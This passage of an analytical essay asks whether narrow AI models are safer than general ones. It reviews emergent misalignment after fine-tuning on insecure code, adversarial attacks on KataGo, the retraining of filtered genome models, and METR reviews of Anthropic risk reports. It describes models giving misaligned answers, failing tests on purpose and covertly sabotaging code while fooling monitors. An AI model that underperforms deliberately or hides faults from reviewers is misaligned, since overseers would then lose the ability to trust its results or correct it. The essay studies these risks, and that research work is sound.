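Gan and colleagues also tested a specialist model for ordinary mistakes and found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote insecure code in 18% of 351 tests. They attribute this to specialisation, but their main results don't include a score for the general model it was built from, so training on code might have made the problem better or worse.

They then steered their specialists with safety directions from a general model, Llama 3.1 8B. Insecure code fell from 18% to 14% of tests, or about 14 fewer failures, and a mathematics model's rate of safe responses rose from 92% to 96%. Neither model lost measurable skill. This gives some support to premise 4, since better steering reduced bad output, at least on benchmarks. However, the steering depended on a generalist's knowledge of what is dangerous.

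### How a narrow lesson spreads

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned general language models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The best-known of these models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

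Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It matters for loss of control because a developer trying to teach a model one narrow skill could give it generally bad aims without noticing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. It also warns that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the rate does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect therefore seems real, but figures such as 20% are unreliable.

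Nadaf compares two explanations for why training a model on bad code affects its unrelated behaviour. The first is that bad code is evidence about the kind of author the model is imitating. The model uses its representation of the author in every subject, so a change to that representation affects its behaviour in all of them. The second is that training changes the model along directions that help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

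The argument from interference applies only to the second explanation, in which features overlap. A model with fewer overlapping features should have less of this problem. In the first explanation, many subjects use the same feature because it is useful to all of them, so giving the features more room would not help.

To test the explanations, Nadaf had an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model process the same replies twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activity gave four main directions for each of four subjects, one of which was code. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subjects' directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. The model had this shared structure before anyone trained it to misbehave.

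Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activity. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These results favour the first explanation, but the intervention was far from precise, since removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. All the measurements come from one model. Fine-tuning that model on insecure code produced no more misaligned answers (1.8–5.2%) than fine-tuning it on the educational version (4.5–8.0%), so the contrast that made the original result striking did not appear.

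The cause of emergent misalignment is still in dispute, but other work also points to what the model contained before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning, using its activity on those questions beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that most explanations rely on complicated and subjective manipulations of a model's internals, and asks whether the spread of misalignment would look surprising given how the original model represents the data.

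II-Medical and the models trained on insecure code were all broad models given narrow training, which left their breadth in place. The coding models could recommend crimes only because they could already discuss crime. Neither case shows what would happen to a model that had been narrow from the start. Mini-Enedina, the beam-analysis model that answers history questions with repetitive nonsense, would be unlikely to praise dictators if it were fine-tuned on faulty beam calculations. But it would probably give bad advice about beams, which could cause a building to collapse.

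### Superhuman at one game

Go programs are narrow from the start. KataGo, one of the strongest, learned by playing against itself and can only play Go and evaluate positions. The rules are exact, and every game has a clear winner. Go is therefore a good place to test whether narrowness alone makes a system reliable.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo. The opponents won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. They win by creating unusual positions in which KataGo makes serious blunders, even though they don't play Go well. People can learn the strategy and win with it unaided.

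Repairs have had limited success. KataGo was still vulnerable after further training against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-built positions that expose the weakness, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the same kind of attack.

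Some harm comes from ordinary errors that an opponent deliberately looks for. A system's average error rate is of little use in predicting this harm. Suppose a specialist that screens files for malware misses one malicious file in 10,000. Criminals who send 10,000 malicious files without knowing its weaknesses will get about one through. But if they find a type of file that it always misses, they can send 10,000 files of that type and get them all through.

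El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that narrow parts are easier to test, which is probably true for ordinary inputs. But a precisely defined task can still have a huge number of possible inputs. Go has far more positions than anyone could check, and self-play mostly visits the ones that strong players reach.

The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Different teams had built those programs, but they shared a weakness, perhaps because they had learned in similar ways. Shared weaknesses are a problem for systems that rely on several specialists to check one another.

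KataGo's blunders have hurt nobody, because the program can only choose where to place a stone, and a bad choice only loses a game. It is safe because of how little its output can affect, so a Go program with worse blunders would be just as safe. If a hospital gave an equally brittle specialist model control over drug doses, the same sort of failure could kill someone.

### Models that know one dangerous subject

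Models of proteins and genomes are also narrow from the start. They learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text, so they can't write a phishing email or plan how to avoid being switched off. The risk of losing control of them is about as low as it is for a Go program.

Narrow models can still be misused, because their one subject can be dangerous. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used genome models called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses can't infect people, and doctors may be able to use them to treat bacterial infections, but the result shows that a model trained only on genetic data can help create a working virus.

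As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model was poor at predicting their genomes. Later in 2025, Black, Hanke and colleagues retrained it on genomes of viruses that infect people. This undid part of the protection, as the model became better at predicting viral genomes it had not been trained on. But it scored only about 0.6 on a test closer to misuse, where guessing would score 0.5, so the retraining did not produce an obviously dangerous tool.

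Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models were also easy to retrain, partly because viral sequences are mostly public. The similarity between the removed data and the remaining data probably matters too. Viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins, so a model trained on millions of non-viral proteins has already learned most of what it needs to model viral ones. If this is right, developers will find it harder to protect a specialist against misuse in the dangerous part of its own subject, where misuse is most likely, than in subjects far from its own.

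Narrowness limits who can misuse these models. A protein model outputs sequences or scores, which are of little use to someone without the training and equipment to act on them, whereas a chatbot can explain each step to a beginner and answer questions when something goes wrong. The research on combining models suggests that this protection weakens if the person can also ask a capable chatbot for help.

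### Safety that rests on limited ability

Recent reviews of leading generalists support the argument that models are safer when they lack the ability to do harm. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

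The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They doubted Anthropic's evidence on alignment but still judged the risk to be low, mostly because of what the models could not do.

Safety that comes from limited capability can disappear as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from two older Claude models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early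 warning threshold. Developers of a generalist are trying to remove its limits, while developers of a specialist could in principle keep some of them permanently.

Whether a narrow system does less harm depends on which abilities it lacks. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. A developer can't filter this ability out of the training data the way it can filter out a subject like virology. A model sabotaging an AI company from the inside would need to write code, understand computer systems and predict what reviewers will check, and a good coding specialist needs all of these skills for its job. Removing its knowledge of virology, law and medieval history would make it narrower but do little to stop it from hiding a fault in a program.

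One advantage of narrow training data is that it gives developers evidence about what a model can't do that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation in tests. Developers usually infer that a model lacks an ability because it fails their tests, but a misaligned model might fail on purpose. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. If developers know that a model was never trained on any chemistry, they have reason to expect it to be bad at chemistry, even if they can't trust its test results. This evidence is only as good as their knowledge of the data, and it isn't available for abilities such as planning, which a model could learn from almost any text.

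### Which harms narrowness changes

Narrowness most clearly reduces the risk of losing control when a system lacks general skills such as using language, planning and operating computers, as Go programs and protein models do. A specialist in programming or in running a company has most of these skills, so its developers still need to monitor it and limit its permissions. A fine-tuned specialist is not clearly safer than its parent model, and it could be less safe because narrow fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment.

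Narrowing a specialist's training data helps prevent misuse outside its subject, at least until somebody retrains the model or supplies the missing knowledge. It does not prevent misuse within the subject, because the harmful use needs the same skill as the legitimate one. A coding model can write malware, and a protein model can work on dangerous proteins. Fine-tuning a generalist into a specialist can make misuse easier, as it did with II-Medical, because the model keeps its knowledge but loses some of its refusals.

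Ordinary mistakes depend more on how people use a system than on how much it knows. Developers can test a specialist model thoroughly on the inputs they expect, which should catch common mistakes. But they can't assume it will handle unusual inputs well, and its narrower training gives it less to draw on in those cases.

The same lack of knowledge can stop a specialist from recognising harm. Suppose an engineer, by mistake or as sabotage, asks a coding assistant for a program that opens the valves in a chemical plant in an order that would cause an explosion. A generalist that knows some chemistry might object, but an assistant trained only on code would write the program.

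Better monitoring of the assistant's internal activity would not solve this. A probe can detect a concept only if the model represents it, and this assistant has no representation of explosive mixtures. If half of all harmful requests look harmless to someone who knows only programming, a perfect monitor for programming concepts will still miss that half. Premise 4 therefore conflicts with premise 1, because removing concepts from a model to make its monitors more accurate also removes some of the concepts those monitors need to detect.

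Developers narrowing a model may do better to leave in enough training text for it to recognise a subject, but not enough to be useful in it, than to remove the subject altogether. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned which questions to refuse much better than their document-filtered one did. However, recognising that a particular order of valves is dangerous is harder than recognising that a request concerns chemistry, and may require the knowledge the developers wanted to remove.

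Developers could instead have a broader model screen requests and allow it to answer only "allow", "block" or "ask a person". The system would then contain a generalist again, but it could not explain its decisions to users or write or run code. Someone could still learn a little from it by sending many slightly different requests and noting which ones it blocked, so developers would also have to limit how often each user can send requests.
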